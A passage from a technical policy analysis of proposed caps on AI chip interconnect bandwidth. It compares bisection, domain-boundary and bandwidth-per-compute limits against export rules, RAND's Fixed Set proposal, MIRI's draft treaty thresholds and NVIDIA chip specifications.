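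Topology explains only part of that gap. Each rack on the ground has 72 links of 100 GB/s, while a satellite in the 3D torus has six of 12.5 GB/s. The satellite's total link bandwidth is therefore 96 times lower, and the torus wiring lowers the bisection bandwidth by another factor of 30. A limit on the bandwidth of each node's links would reflect the factor of 96 but not the factor of 30.

The figure of 28,800 TB/s is also uncertain by a factor of two. Van Berkel multiplies 8,000 racks by 7.2 TB/s and halves the result. In the text, he halves it because half the racks send to the other half, which describes a non-blocking tree. In the table, he attributes the halving to 2:1 oversubscription. If both apply, the correct value is 14,400 TB/s, and a cap would bind after a 3.6-fold cut. The text and table also differ by a factor of two for the tori, where the table matches the formulas above.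 A legal definition would have to settle such questions in advance.

### Larger batches and slower links

One million tokens per step is very few for a machine of this size. Each rack would receive 125 tokens, and a step would last 3 milliseconds. Developers have reported much larger batches. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) lists 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3, up to 16 million for Llama 3.1 405B and 67 million for the Chinese model Kimi-K2. DeepSeek-V3 used 15,360 sequences per step, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), or about 63 million tokens at 4,096 tokens each. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 94.4 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

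Bisection intensity rises with batch size, so a batch of 63 million tokens lowers the requirement from 4,000 TB/s to 64 TB/s. But the formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The chips therefore perform fewer operations per token, but the gradients of all the parameters still have to cross the cut. The table shows the bisection bandwidth that the same 8,000 racks would need to sustain 2,000 EFLOP/s with each model's batch size and share of active parameters.

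| Example | Tokens per step | Needed if all parameters are active | Needed with the actual share | Cut from 28,800 TB/s before a cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Berkel's model | 1 million | 4,000 TB/s | 4,000 TB/s | 7-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 million | 250 TB/s | 250 TB/s | 115-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 million | 64 TB/s | 1,150 TB/s | 25-fold |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 million | 42 TB/s | 1,380 TB/s | 21-fold |

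Even these requirements are probably too high. The 12 bytes per parameter include weights and related numbers as well as gradients. If each half of the machine first adds up its own gradients and sends the sum to the other half, only 2 bytes per parameter have to cross in each direction with 16-bit gradients. That divides every requirement in the table by six.

A bigger problem for a bisection cap is that the bottleneck in this machine is each rack's own links, not the middle of the network. With 16-bit numbers, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, and in a ring all-reduce each rack sends almost twice that. At 7.2 TB/s, this takes about 0.56 seconds. The racks would need only 0.28 seconds to process a batch of 94 million tokens, so they would wait for their links however much bandwidth the middle had. The ring would cross the middle once in each direction and use 7.2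 TB/s of the 28,800 TB/s available there.

An owner can shorten the exchange by spreading each copy of the model over several racks, so each rack handles a smaller part of the gradient. With 16 racks per copy, the exchange takes about 0.035 seconds and uses 115 TB/s across the middle, still a tiny share of the bandwidth there. A limit on the links of each rack or chip would constrain gradient traffic long before a limit on the bisection would. Van Berkel's conclusion that training in orbit would be slow still holds, because the satellites' links are even slower.

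Van Berkel leaves out all-to-all traffic, which could use much more of the bisection bandwidth. *To Reconfigure or Not to Reconfigure* (2026) reports that this traffic takes up 33 to 55 per cent of each training step in mixture-of-experts models. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical comparison of trees and tori, finds that full bisection bandwidth helps all-to-all traffic at large scale. But engineers can keep this traffic local. Each of DeepSeek-V3's expert groups spanned only eight servers, and a cut through the middle of a large cluster need not split a group. Van Berkel also cautions that bisection bandwidth is meaningful only for data that crosses the cut.

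To slow training on 8,000 racks, a cap would therefore have to be at most around 200 TB/s for the models in the table that developers have trained. But at 100 GB/s per chip, a non-blocking tree reaches 200 TB/s with only 4,000 chips, or 56 racks. The cap would restrict this smaller machine while allowing 8,000 racks with little bisection bandwidth.

### Which chips to halve

The law would also have to specify which set of chips to divide. Suppose an owner has 1,000 chips in a non-blocking tree and attaches another 1,000 with a single cable. The worst equal split now separates the two groups, so the combined system's bisection bandwidth is the bandwidth of that one cable, even though the original machine is as fast as before.

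DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer has a similar layout because it cost less than joining all the servers under a third layer of switches. Its 10,000 A100 chips are split between two zones, each with about 600 servers and its own tree of switches. If each server has one 25 GB/s port, a single zone has a bisection bandwidth of about 7.5 TB/s. The figure for the whole cluster depends on the links between the zones and is probably lower. DeepSeek reports in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* that even tasks using every server run efficiently. Under a bisection cap, the owner of such a cluster would have a reason to declare it as one machine or two, whichever gave the lower figure.

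A rule could prevent this by applying the cap to every group of chips above a certain size. In the first example, the cap would then apply to the original 1,000 chips on their own. This would make the calculation much harder, because an inspector would have to find the lowest-bandwidth cut of each possible group and then the group for which that bandwidth is highest.

### Networks that software can rewire

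Some machines have no fixed bisection bandwidth. An optical circuit switch uses tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another, so software can change which chips are connected without anyone moving a cable. Commercial models take about 10 milliseconds to do this, according to *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022), and an owner can use them to split a cluster into smaller ones, each with its own topology.

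Google's TPU v4 machine has 64 blocks of 64 chips. Electrical cables fix the wiring inside each block, and 48 optical switches connect the blocks. A user can arrange 512 chips as a cube of 8 by 8 by 8 or as a long torus of 4 by 4 by 32. Splitting the chips into two equal halves severs at least 128 links in the cube but as few as 32 in the long torus. At 50 GB/s per link, the rate McClure and colleagues cite for TPU v4, the same chips and cables have a bisection bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s as a cube or 1.6 TB/s as a long torus. All 4,096 chips together can form a torus with 25.6 TB/s. The switches can also isolate groups of blocks from one another, which reduces the whole machine's bisection bandwidth to zero.

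An inspection would record only the topology in use at the time. Google keeps one topology throughout a training job, and most optical networks change theirs only before a job or between phases of communication. *SHORTCUT* (2025) examines changes within a single all-reduce. If switches can change that quickly, even a measurement taken during training could mislead. For example, if each chip is connected to only one other chip at a time, the pairs can always be divided into two groups with no link between them. The bisection bandwidth is then zero at every moment, even though the chips can complete an all-to-all by changing partners.

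The law could instead count the highest value the switches can reach, much as the 2022 US chip rule counted any transfer rate a chip was "programmable to have". That value is hard to find. Green and colleagues kept the fixed cables of Google's machines and used optimisation to find new settings for the optical switches. In simulation, their networks carried on average 1.6 times as much all-to-all traffic as the best torus settings, and 2.1 times as much random traffic. Under a rule based on the highest possible value, a better algorithm could put an existing machine over the cap without new hardware.

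A cruder calculation gives an upper limit without the search. The 64 blocks of the TPU v4 machine have 3,072 optical links between them. If the blocks are divided at random into two equal groups, each link has a 32 in 63 chance of crossing between the groups, so the average split cuts about 1,560 links. The worst split can't cut more than the average, so no setting of the switches can give the machine more than about 1,560 links across the bisection, or 78 TB/s, about three times the value of the ordinary torus. An inspector could check this limit by counting links. But it would be the same for every topology that uses those links, so a cap based on it wouldn't distinguish a well-connected machine from a collection of isolated ones.

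## The case for limiting total bandwidth inside a domain or across its boundary

An inspector can calculate a group's aggregate bandwidth by adding up the bandwidth of its links, without searching for the worst cut of the network. But a limit on "aggregate bandwidth" could apply to either the total inside a domain or the total across its boundary. Most recent proposals would cap bandwidth across the boundary, and no law or treaty draft appears to cap the total inside a domain.

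### Total domain bandwidth

The best argument for a domain cap is that a per-chip limit doesn't account for the number of chips. If each chip had the same interconnect bandwidth, Google's 9,216-chip Ironwood domain would have 128 times the total bandwidth of a 72-chip NVIDIA rack, yet both would get the same result under a per-chip limit. Manufacturers also sell some domains as finished products and advertise their total bandwidth, so an export official could look it up before the sale.

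Total bandwidth rises with either the number of chips or the bandwidth of each, so a cap of 3.2 TB/s in one direction would allow eight chips at 400 GB/s or 64 chips at 50 GB/s. In the Llama 3.1 example from the first section, each of the eight chips sends about 470 megabytes in an all-reduce, which takes 1.2 milliseconds at 400 GB/s. With 64 chips in a ring, each sends about 530 megabytes, which takes nearly 11 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. An owner who wanted to train this way would choose the eight fast chips.

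The total also gives no information about the wiring, as the sixteen-chip example showed. A more serious problem is that a domain cap could hurt the use of finished models more than training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 8-way tensor parallelism, which fits inside an eight-chip server. Eight H100s have a total of 3.6 TB/s in one direction, so any cap above that would not affect this kind of training. Companies that run very large models want bigger domains. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that develops ways to verify how data centres use their chips, treats a 72-chip rack as the right size for serving a model with six trillion parameters. A cap low enough to break up such racks would make serving the model less efficient, while a developer could still join thousands of eight-chip servers over an ordinary cluster network for training.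 To prevent that, the drafter would have to limit the connections between domains.

### From Fixed Set to treaty verification

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed such a limit in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. A Fixed Set is a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but that the owner cannot easily network with chips outside the group. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) credits Kulp's group with introducing the mechanism. BIS had asked about much the same idea in 2023, in a question about sealed groups of up to 256 chips.

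In export policy, the seller would build the restriction into the product. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets among the ways to make chips less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited purposes. Scher and Thiergart (2024) applied the idea to verification, arguing that a bandwidth limit could block training while allowing inference (running a finished model). They also calculated some tentative limits. Under a treaty with such a limit, a company could keep serving its customers while giving other countries evidence that it was not training a new model.

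This version also works for existing data centres, because the operator can slow traffic with a device or program at the edge of each group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a software monitor on two servers in a project Scher supervised, and the company Amodo has built a prototype that uses a network processor to limit each server tray's traffic.

### How much traffic crosses the boundary

A boundary cap relies on a difference between training and inference. Both need fast links within a group of dozens or perhaps a few hundred chips, but training also requires the groups to combine gradients with each other. In inference, each group handles its own requests, so it doesn't need to exchange data with other groups.

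Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the size of this difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients take up:

gradient size = 671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB

Each node, meaning a group that holds a full copy of the model, sends and receives this amount in every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the node needs about 134 GB/s in each direction. The estimate uses a rounded figure of 10¹¹ bytes per second, or 100 GB/s.

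For inference, they assume that each chip processes about 10,000 tokens per second and that a token takes up two bytes:

inference traffic = 72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth across the boundary as inference. Both figures are rough. A ring all-reduce would nearly double the training figure, while methods that exchange gradients less often would greatly lower it. The inference figure is probably too low for a busy commercial service. Lucid Computing allows four bytes per token for text, triples that for encryption and formatting, and estimates that requests with many images could bring 60 MB/s into a 72-chip rack. Even then, training would need more than 2,000 times as much. Lucid's estimates come from an appendix that it generated with Anthropic's Claude, so they deserve some caution, but even large errors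 would not close the gap.

### Where to set the cap

The proposed caps differ by a factor of up to 8,000. Network engineers usually measure bandwidth in bits per second, and 1 Gbit/s is 0.125 GB/s. The table compares the proposals using Sarbakysh and Moskvin's traffic estimates, with the inference figure scaled up for the 256-chip group.

| Proposal | Group | Cap on the group | Cap ÷ inference need | Time to send 1.34 TB of gradients |
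|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's 2023 question | up to 256 chips | 1 GB/s | about 200 | 22 minutes |
| Lucid Computing | 72 chips | 1 Gbit/s each way | about 90 | 3 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, upper end | one node (72 chips assumed) | 10 Mbit/s | 0.9 | 12 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, lower end | one node (72 chips assumed) | 1 Mbit/s | 0.09 | 124 days |

Even 22 minutes is a severe delay when a normal step takes ten seconds. The limits in the last two rows are too strict for the inference they are supposed to allow. The example node needs about 11.5 Mbit/s, slightly more than the upper end of the range, and at 1 Mbit/s it could do less than a tenth of its work. Lucid's figure leaves room for images and sudden increases in demand. It also gives a developer more room for training methods that exchange less data.

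A very low cap makes loading a new model slow. With 16-bit numbers, a model's parameters take up as much space as its gradients, so the last column also gives the time to load DeepSeek-R1 from outside. Few companies would accept a 12-day wait to load a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest averaging the traffic over a longer period, allowing occasional bursts, or loading models through a server that the inspector trusts.

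A limit on outgoing traffic alone might be simpler. It would not restrict loading a model, which only sends data inwards, but it would still apply to an all-reduce, which requires each group to send as well as receive. BIS's 2023 question allowed for this by asking for a limit in "at least one" direction. Some companies already have a reason to restrict outgoing traffic, because doing so slows the theft of a model's parameters. Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures.

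The drafter must also decide whether to cap the capacity of the links or the traffic they carry. A rack with a 100 GB/s port and a device that limits that port to 1 Gbit/s would comply with Lucid's design. Under the "programmable to have" wording of the 2022 chip rule, the same port might count at its full 100 GB/s.

### Models that do not fit inside one group

When a model is too large for one group, its layers must be spread over several groups, and much more than gradients crosses the boundary. Lucid Computing considers a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size its racks are meant to serve. At eight bytes per parameter, training needs 480 TB of memory. A rack has 13.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory, so one copy of the model would need a pipeline of 36 racks.

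Each token then crosses 35 boundaries on the way forward and 35 on the way back, with about 32 kilobytes at each crossing, or about 2.3 megabytes per token. Lucid estimates that without a cap each rack would process 12,000 tokens per second, so the average rack would have to move about 27.5 GB/s. The cap allows 0.125 GB/s, which makes training 220 times slower.

That estimate is probably too high by about a factor of two. It assumes a rack can perform 720 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, a guide to the latest US chip rule, gives the same type of rack a TPP of 2,592,000, which corresponds to 324 quadrillion of these operations per second. The higher figure probably includes a hardware shortcut for matrices with many zeros, which ordinary training does not use. Slower racks need less data to keep them busy, so the slowdown would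 be closer to 100-fold.

Lucid's main claim is a slowdown of at least 350-fold, even if the developer compresses the data and uses extra memory. But this depends heavily on a second device, a router that sends each incoming request to a random rack, so a rack that holds one part of the model cannot reliably reach the rack that holds the next. If the owner could get around the router, Lucid's estimate would drop to about 25-fold with compression, and the correction for the rack's speed would halve that. Lucid has not yet built or tested the design.

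### Training inside the boundary

A boundary cap does not slow training that fits inside one group. By TPP, a rack of 72 NVIDIA B200 chips equals about 164 H100s. Training Llama 3.1 405B on that rack would take more than 18 years, based on an estimate that the training requires 18,500 H100s for 60 days. But DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At the same efficiency, one rack would need about two years, and a sealed group of 256 B200s would need less than seven months. DeepSeek-V3 would fit in the rack's memory at eight bytes per parameter.

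The size of the group therefore matters as much as the bandwidth across its boundary. A 256-chip limit that seemed safe in 2023 allows much more training with newer chips, so limiting the group's total TPP would be better.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that the gap between training and inference may not exist for every method. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, is largely inference with a small amount of conventional training. LoRA trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so it produces less traffic. These methods usually start from an existing model, so a boundary cap is a better defence against new large models than against improvements to old ones.

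### The draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be made safe. States would register and monitor every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) sets out the draft's criteria for which chips belong to the same cluster.

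Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, are "networked to perform workloads together", or have an "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" above 25 Gbit/s. The draft defines that bandwidth as the sum of the bandwidth between distinct hosts, the computers or chassis that contain the chips.

An owner may connect chips at more than 25 Gbit/s, but the chips on both sides of the connection then count together towards the limit of 16 H100s. This threshold matters mainly for separate sites, where an owner might deny that the chips work together. It hardly matters within a data centre, because all the chips are in the same place. An inspector who finds a connection above 25 Gbit/s between two sites can count their chips as one cluster without proving what they were doing.

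MIRI chose a figure below the speed of AI interconnects but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre, to avoid catching ordinary people by accident. One 100 GB/s port on a high-end network adapter is 32 times as fast as the threshold.

Someone could hide thousands of small groups of chips, each below the registration limit, and train a model across them over slower connections. The draft already prohibited this because the chips would be working together, but an inspector who found one group might not be able to show that it belonged to a larger network.

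In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to deal with this. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The change matters most for older chips. An 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the compute score, so the old text allowed an unregistered group of about 50 A100s with 4,000 GB, while the new text allows 16. If training takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, the largest model that fits in such a group falls from 250–500 billion parameters to 80–160 billion.

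MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many groups. A network of tens of thousands of sites would also be harder to hide from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The exact multiples are uncertain because the estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested sizes. MIRI chose to limit what each group could contain because a lower bandwidth threshold would have begun to include ordinary internet connections.

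### Linked data centres in the US rule

The same question of when to count separate sites together now arises in US export controls. BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

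Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. It is calculated like total domain bandwidth, but it adds up computing performance instead of data rates. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts only the computing power that the restricted companies can use. By the National Law Review's calculation, BIS's threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or five racks of 72 B200s each, far more than the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft.

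The sum covers "linked data centers", so a company can't stay below the threshold by renting chips at several sites. WilmerHale describes these as sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as the relevant activities. The links may be digital as well as physical. All of these law firms' accounts describe linkage by how the sites operate, and none mentions a minimum bandwidth.

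A definition based on operation suits a limit on rented computing power. A company that rents 400 H100s at each of two sites can use 800, however slow the connection between them. But many ordinary cloud services also balance workloads and copy data between sites, so BIS's approach requires the exporter to find out a good deal about the customer's business. If a data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. MIRI's threshold of 25 Gbit/s gives an inspector a number to check, although an owner can stay just below it.

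Operators are making the edge of a site less useful as a legal boundary. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google intends to run a campus of data centres as a single system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect clusters in different regions. A boundary cap for such a system would have to apply to defined groups of chips inside the buildings.

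### Sums that grow with the number of hosts

A limit on the sum of bandwidth between hosts treats small and large sites differently. If 30 hosts each have a 1 Gbit/s network port, the total is 30 Gbit/s, which is above the figure in MIRI's draft. Two hosts with 10 Gbit/s ports total only 20 Gbit/s, although each can send data ten times as fast.

The wording also leaves open which bandwidths to add. If ten hosts with 1 Gbit/s ports share a switch, the ports add up to 10 Gbit/s. But the hosts form 45 pairs, each of which can communicate at 1 Gbit/s, so adding the bandwidth of every pair gives 45 Gbit/s. The same equipment therefore falls below or above the threshold depending on the method.

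Neither problem matters much in the treaty, which uses the sum only to decide which chips to count together. Both would matter a great deal if a legislator copied the 25 Gbit/s figure as a cap on a whole site. Each rack at a site with 8,000 racks would get about 0.4 MB/s, less than a third of what Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate inference needs, while each rack at a site with two would get more than 1,000 times what it needs for inference.

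Lucid Computing avoids this by setting the cap for each rack. A site's total then grows with the number of racks, but no rack gets a faster connection. In a ring all-reduce, the amount each rack sends hardly changes as more racks join, so the cap delays the exchange about equally at any scale.

Under a fixed cap per group, an owner could still gain bandwidth by splitting groups. A 72-chip rack split into nine groups of eight would get nine allowances of 1 Gbit/s rather than one. The drafter could instead set the allowance per chip, at about 14 Mbit/s in Lucid's design, but a group of 720 chips would then have ten times the bandwidth of a 72-chip group for exchanging the same gradients. A per-chip allowance therefore also needs a maximum group size.

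## The case for limiting bandwidth per unit of compute

The faster a chip computes, the more data it needs from other chips each second. Links of 400 GB/s may be ample for a slow chip and still leave a fast one waiting. Bandwidth per unit of compute takes this into account. If a chip doesn't compute while it exchanges data:

time exchanging ÷ time computing = bytes per operation the job needs ÷ bytes per operation the chip can exchange

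In the Llama 3.1 example from the first section, each of eight chips sends about 470 megabytes per all-reduce. The model has 126 layers and performs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass, so each chip sends about 118 GB in total and receives the same amount. Each chip also performs about 830 trillion operations, so the job needs 0.29 bytes per thousand operations, counting both directions. An H100 can exchange 0.91 bytes per thousand operations, so it spends 0.31 seconds exchanging data for every second of computing at its peak rate. An H800 has the same peak computing rate, but its slower links can exchange only 0.40 bytes per thousand operations, so it spends 0.71 seconds.

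*Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution* (2024) measured the same effect. Tensor-parallel exchanges took 10 per cent of training time on chips joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link, and 29 per cent on a cluster of A40s without such fast links.

The ratio also compares chips of different sizes fairly. NVIDIA's B200 combines two dies in one package and has twice the link bandwidth of an H100, but it computes more than twice as fast. A per-chip limit would treat the B200 as better connected, although it has slightly less bandwidth per operation. Under a ratio cap, four dies get the same total allowance for external links whether the manufacturer sells them separately or in one package.

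### An older formula with a bandwidth discount

No export rule or treaty draft appears to cap this ratio. The closest precedent is Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which US controls on computer exports used from 1991 to 2006. A technical note in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the agency that later became BIS, sets out the calculation. The exporter first adjusted each processor's rate for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it handled:

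theoretical performance (TP) = rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. The exporter then added up the processors, fastest first, and discounted all but the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

For processors that had separate memories and exchanged data over channels, the discount depended on the bandwidth of those channels:

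C = base × the lesser of 1 and (total channel bandwidth of the processor ÷ 20 MB/s)

The base was 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that.

Suppose a machine has four processors of 40 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) each. If each processor has 5 MB/s of channel bandwidth, C is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and the CTP is 40 + 3 × 0.1875 × 40 = 62.5 Mtops. With 20 MB/s channels, C rises to 0.75 and the CTP to 130 Mtops. The faster channels roughly double the machine's rating without any change to its processors.

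The formula did not apply the bandwidth discount to the 2nd to 12th processors if they exceeded 50 Mtops each, which is odd because slow channels hold back fast processors most. Four processors of 60 Mtops with the same 5 MB/s channels would have a CTP of 195 Mtops, more than three times that of the 40 Mtops machine.

CTP was also not a true ratio, because its 20 MB/s constant was the same for slow and fast processors. A 100 GB/s network port carries 5,000 times that much, so no current AI chip would receive a discount.

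### Why BIS replaced the formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP mainly because CTP rated clusters of cheap microprocessors as equal to vector supercomputers, which process long lists of numbers at once and mattered more for national security. CTP also overstated scientific computing capability by up to a factor of two because it counted operations on short numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records the computer industry's complaint that Mtops no longer reflected rapid innovation.

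The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also objected to how CTP combined processors, because it complicated the calculation with "no offsetting benefit to national security". *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (BIS, 2006) adds that some calculations required proprietary design details, and that experts still had trouble agreeing on the result. BIS had considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but found that all the alternatives raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data.

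The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies a vector processor's rate by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3. Bandwidth doesn't affect the score, but the type of network does. Under the guide, exporters count all the processors in a machine with a proprietary high-performance network, but only the fastest server in a cluster joined by a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. In the guide's examples, 1,024 processors in a Cray XT3 score 1.6, above the control threshold of 0.75. Equally fast processors in four-processor servers on Ethernet score 0.006, however many servers the cluster has.

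The objection about proprietary data is weaker for AI chips, because manufacturers usually advertise both link bandwidth and arithmetic rate.

### The ratio for seven NVIDIA chips

NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, but that rate relies on a shortcut for matrices with many zeros. The dense rate, which doesn't use the shortcut, is half as high. The table uses dense 16-bit rates and counts bandwidth in both directions, so its ratios are twice what they would be with one-way bandwidth, which the sixteen-chip example uses.

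| Chip | Links, both directions | Dense 16-bit rate | Bytes per thousand operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 GB/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 2.4 |
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 1.9 |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 1.3 |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 0.9 |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 0.4 |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 148 TFLOP/s | 6.1 |
| B200 | 1,800 GB/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 0.8 |

The V100 and A100 figures come from *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). For the B200, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 2,250 TFLOP/s, while *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (2024) uses 2,500, which would lower the ratio to 0.7. The 2,250 figure matches the TPP that National Law Review gives for a rack of these chips.

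The H20 figures are less official. IFP, a US think tank, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* agree on them. But a prospective buyer who could not find an official datasheet asked on NVIDIA's forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, and was referred to the sales team.

The table has no Huawei chip. IFP reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 60 per cent of an H100's performance at inference, but inference speed depends heavily on memory, so that figure isn't enough to calculate the chip's bandwidth per unit of compute.

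### Why a cap would restrict the H20 first

A cap of 1 byte per thousand operations would restrict the H20 and allow the H100, although the H100 is far better for training. NVIDIA cut the H20's arithmetic speed but kept its link bandwidth, which raised its ratio of bandwidth to compute to almost seven times the H100's.

The H20 does spend little time waiting on communication, as its ratio of bandwidth to compute suggests. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) found that tensor-parallel communication took a much smaller share of time on H20s than on A800s. But a chip that seldom waits can still be slow. At peak rates, the forward run in the Llama example takes eight H100s about 1.1 seconds, including 0.26 seconds of communication, and takes eight H800s 1.4 seconds. Eight H20s also spend 0.26 seconds on communication, but they take 5.9 seconds in total because their arithmetic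 is much slower. An H100 running at 15 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate could match an H20 running at its full rate.

A lower cap doesn't solve this. At 0.5 bytes per thousand operations, an H100 could keep 495 GB/s of link bandwidth and an H20 only 74 GB/s. The cap would also restrict inference more than training in this case, because IFP puts the H20 about 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at inference.

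Older chips have the same problem. From the V100 to the H100, link bandwidth tripled but arithmetic performance grew nearly eightfold, so the ratio fell from 2.4 to 0.9. A cap of 1 would restrict the V100 and A100 while allowing the more powerful chips that replaced them. Regulators normally raise thresholds as technology improves. In 1994, for example, the Bureau of Export Administration raised its threshold for defining a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 Mtops. With a ratio, they would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover new chips, and each reduction would restrict more old ones.

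### The choice of number format

The ratio of bandwidth to compute depends on the number format. With 900 GB/s of links, the H20 has about 12 bytes per thousand operations in TF32 (which takes up 32 bits), 6 with 16-bit numbers and 3 with 8-bit numbers. The H100's ratio falls from 0.9 with 16-bit numbers to 0.45 with 8-bit numbers. If the law did not name a format, a manufacturer would quote the fastest one, because it gives the lowest ratio.

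Dividing bandwidth by TPP instead of by the raw rate removes most of this difference, because an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one in TPP.

However, the data exchanged does not always shrink in proportion to the bits used per number. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes all-to-all exchanges that send each value to the experts in one byte and return it in two, for a total of three bytes instead of the four that 16-bit numbers would need. If a chip computes twice as fast with 8-bit numbers but its traffic falls by only a quarter, the exchange takes 1.5 times as long relative to the computing. A ratio based on TPP would show no change.

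### Adding arithmetic or adding chips

A manufacturer can comply with a ratio cap by making the chip more powerful. Under a cap of 1 byte per thousand operations, an H20 would need its link bandwidth cut to 148 GB/s or its arithmetic rate raised to 900 TFLOP/s, which would make it close to an H100. A less scrupulous manufacturer could add arithmetic units that training hardly uses, or publish an inflated peak rate.

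The cap doesn't limit the size of a machine either, because 10,000 H800s have the same ratio as one. The ratio for the chip's own links is also a poor guide to the network between servers. According to *Comprehensive Performance Modeling*, the H200, which has the same arithmetic rate and links as the H100, gets 50 GB/s in each direction from InfiniBand. Counting both directions, that is 0.1 bytes per thousand operations, a ninth of what the chip has inside its server. An owner could improve this network later without changing the chips.

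### Combining the ratio with a compute limit

The performance density test in BIS's 2023 rule is a ratio that applies only above a compute floor. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) notes that BIS set the threshold just below the A100's density of 6.04. A bandwidth ratio could work the same way. For example, a chip could need a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its bandwidth exceeded 4 bytes per thousand operations.

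This rule gives sensible results for the chips in the table. The A100, A800, H100, H800 and B200 need a licence because of their compute, and the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, needs one because of its ratio. The V100 does not need one. Inflating the peak rate is also risky, because a higher rate brings the chip's TPP closer to the compute limit of 4,800.

But the H20 paradox also arises for chips between the two compute thresholds. A new version of the H20 with the same links and 230 TFLOP/s would have a TPP of about 3,700 and a ratio of 3.9. It would escape both tests despite being over 50 per cent faster than the original. A plain limit of 600 GB/s on chips in this range would cover both versions and still allow the V100.

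A limit on the ratio handles small chips better than a plain bandwidth limit does. A chip with 100 TFLOP/s and 500 GB/s would stay below the plain limit, but ten of them would match an H100's arithmetic and have ample bandwidth to work together. The chip has 5 GB/s per TFLOP/s, so a ratio threshold of 4 would cover it. But BIS's density test already discourages buyers from combining small chips, so the plain limit closes the more serious gap.

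### Discounting compute that the links cannot use

The other repair is to modernise CTP. A government would cap the total compute of a group, but count a chip's compute only as far as its links could keep it supplied:

counted compute = the lesser of the chip's compute and (its bandwidth ÷ a reference ratio)

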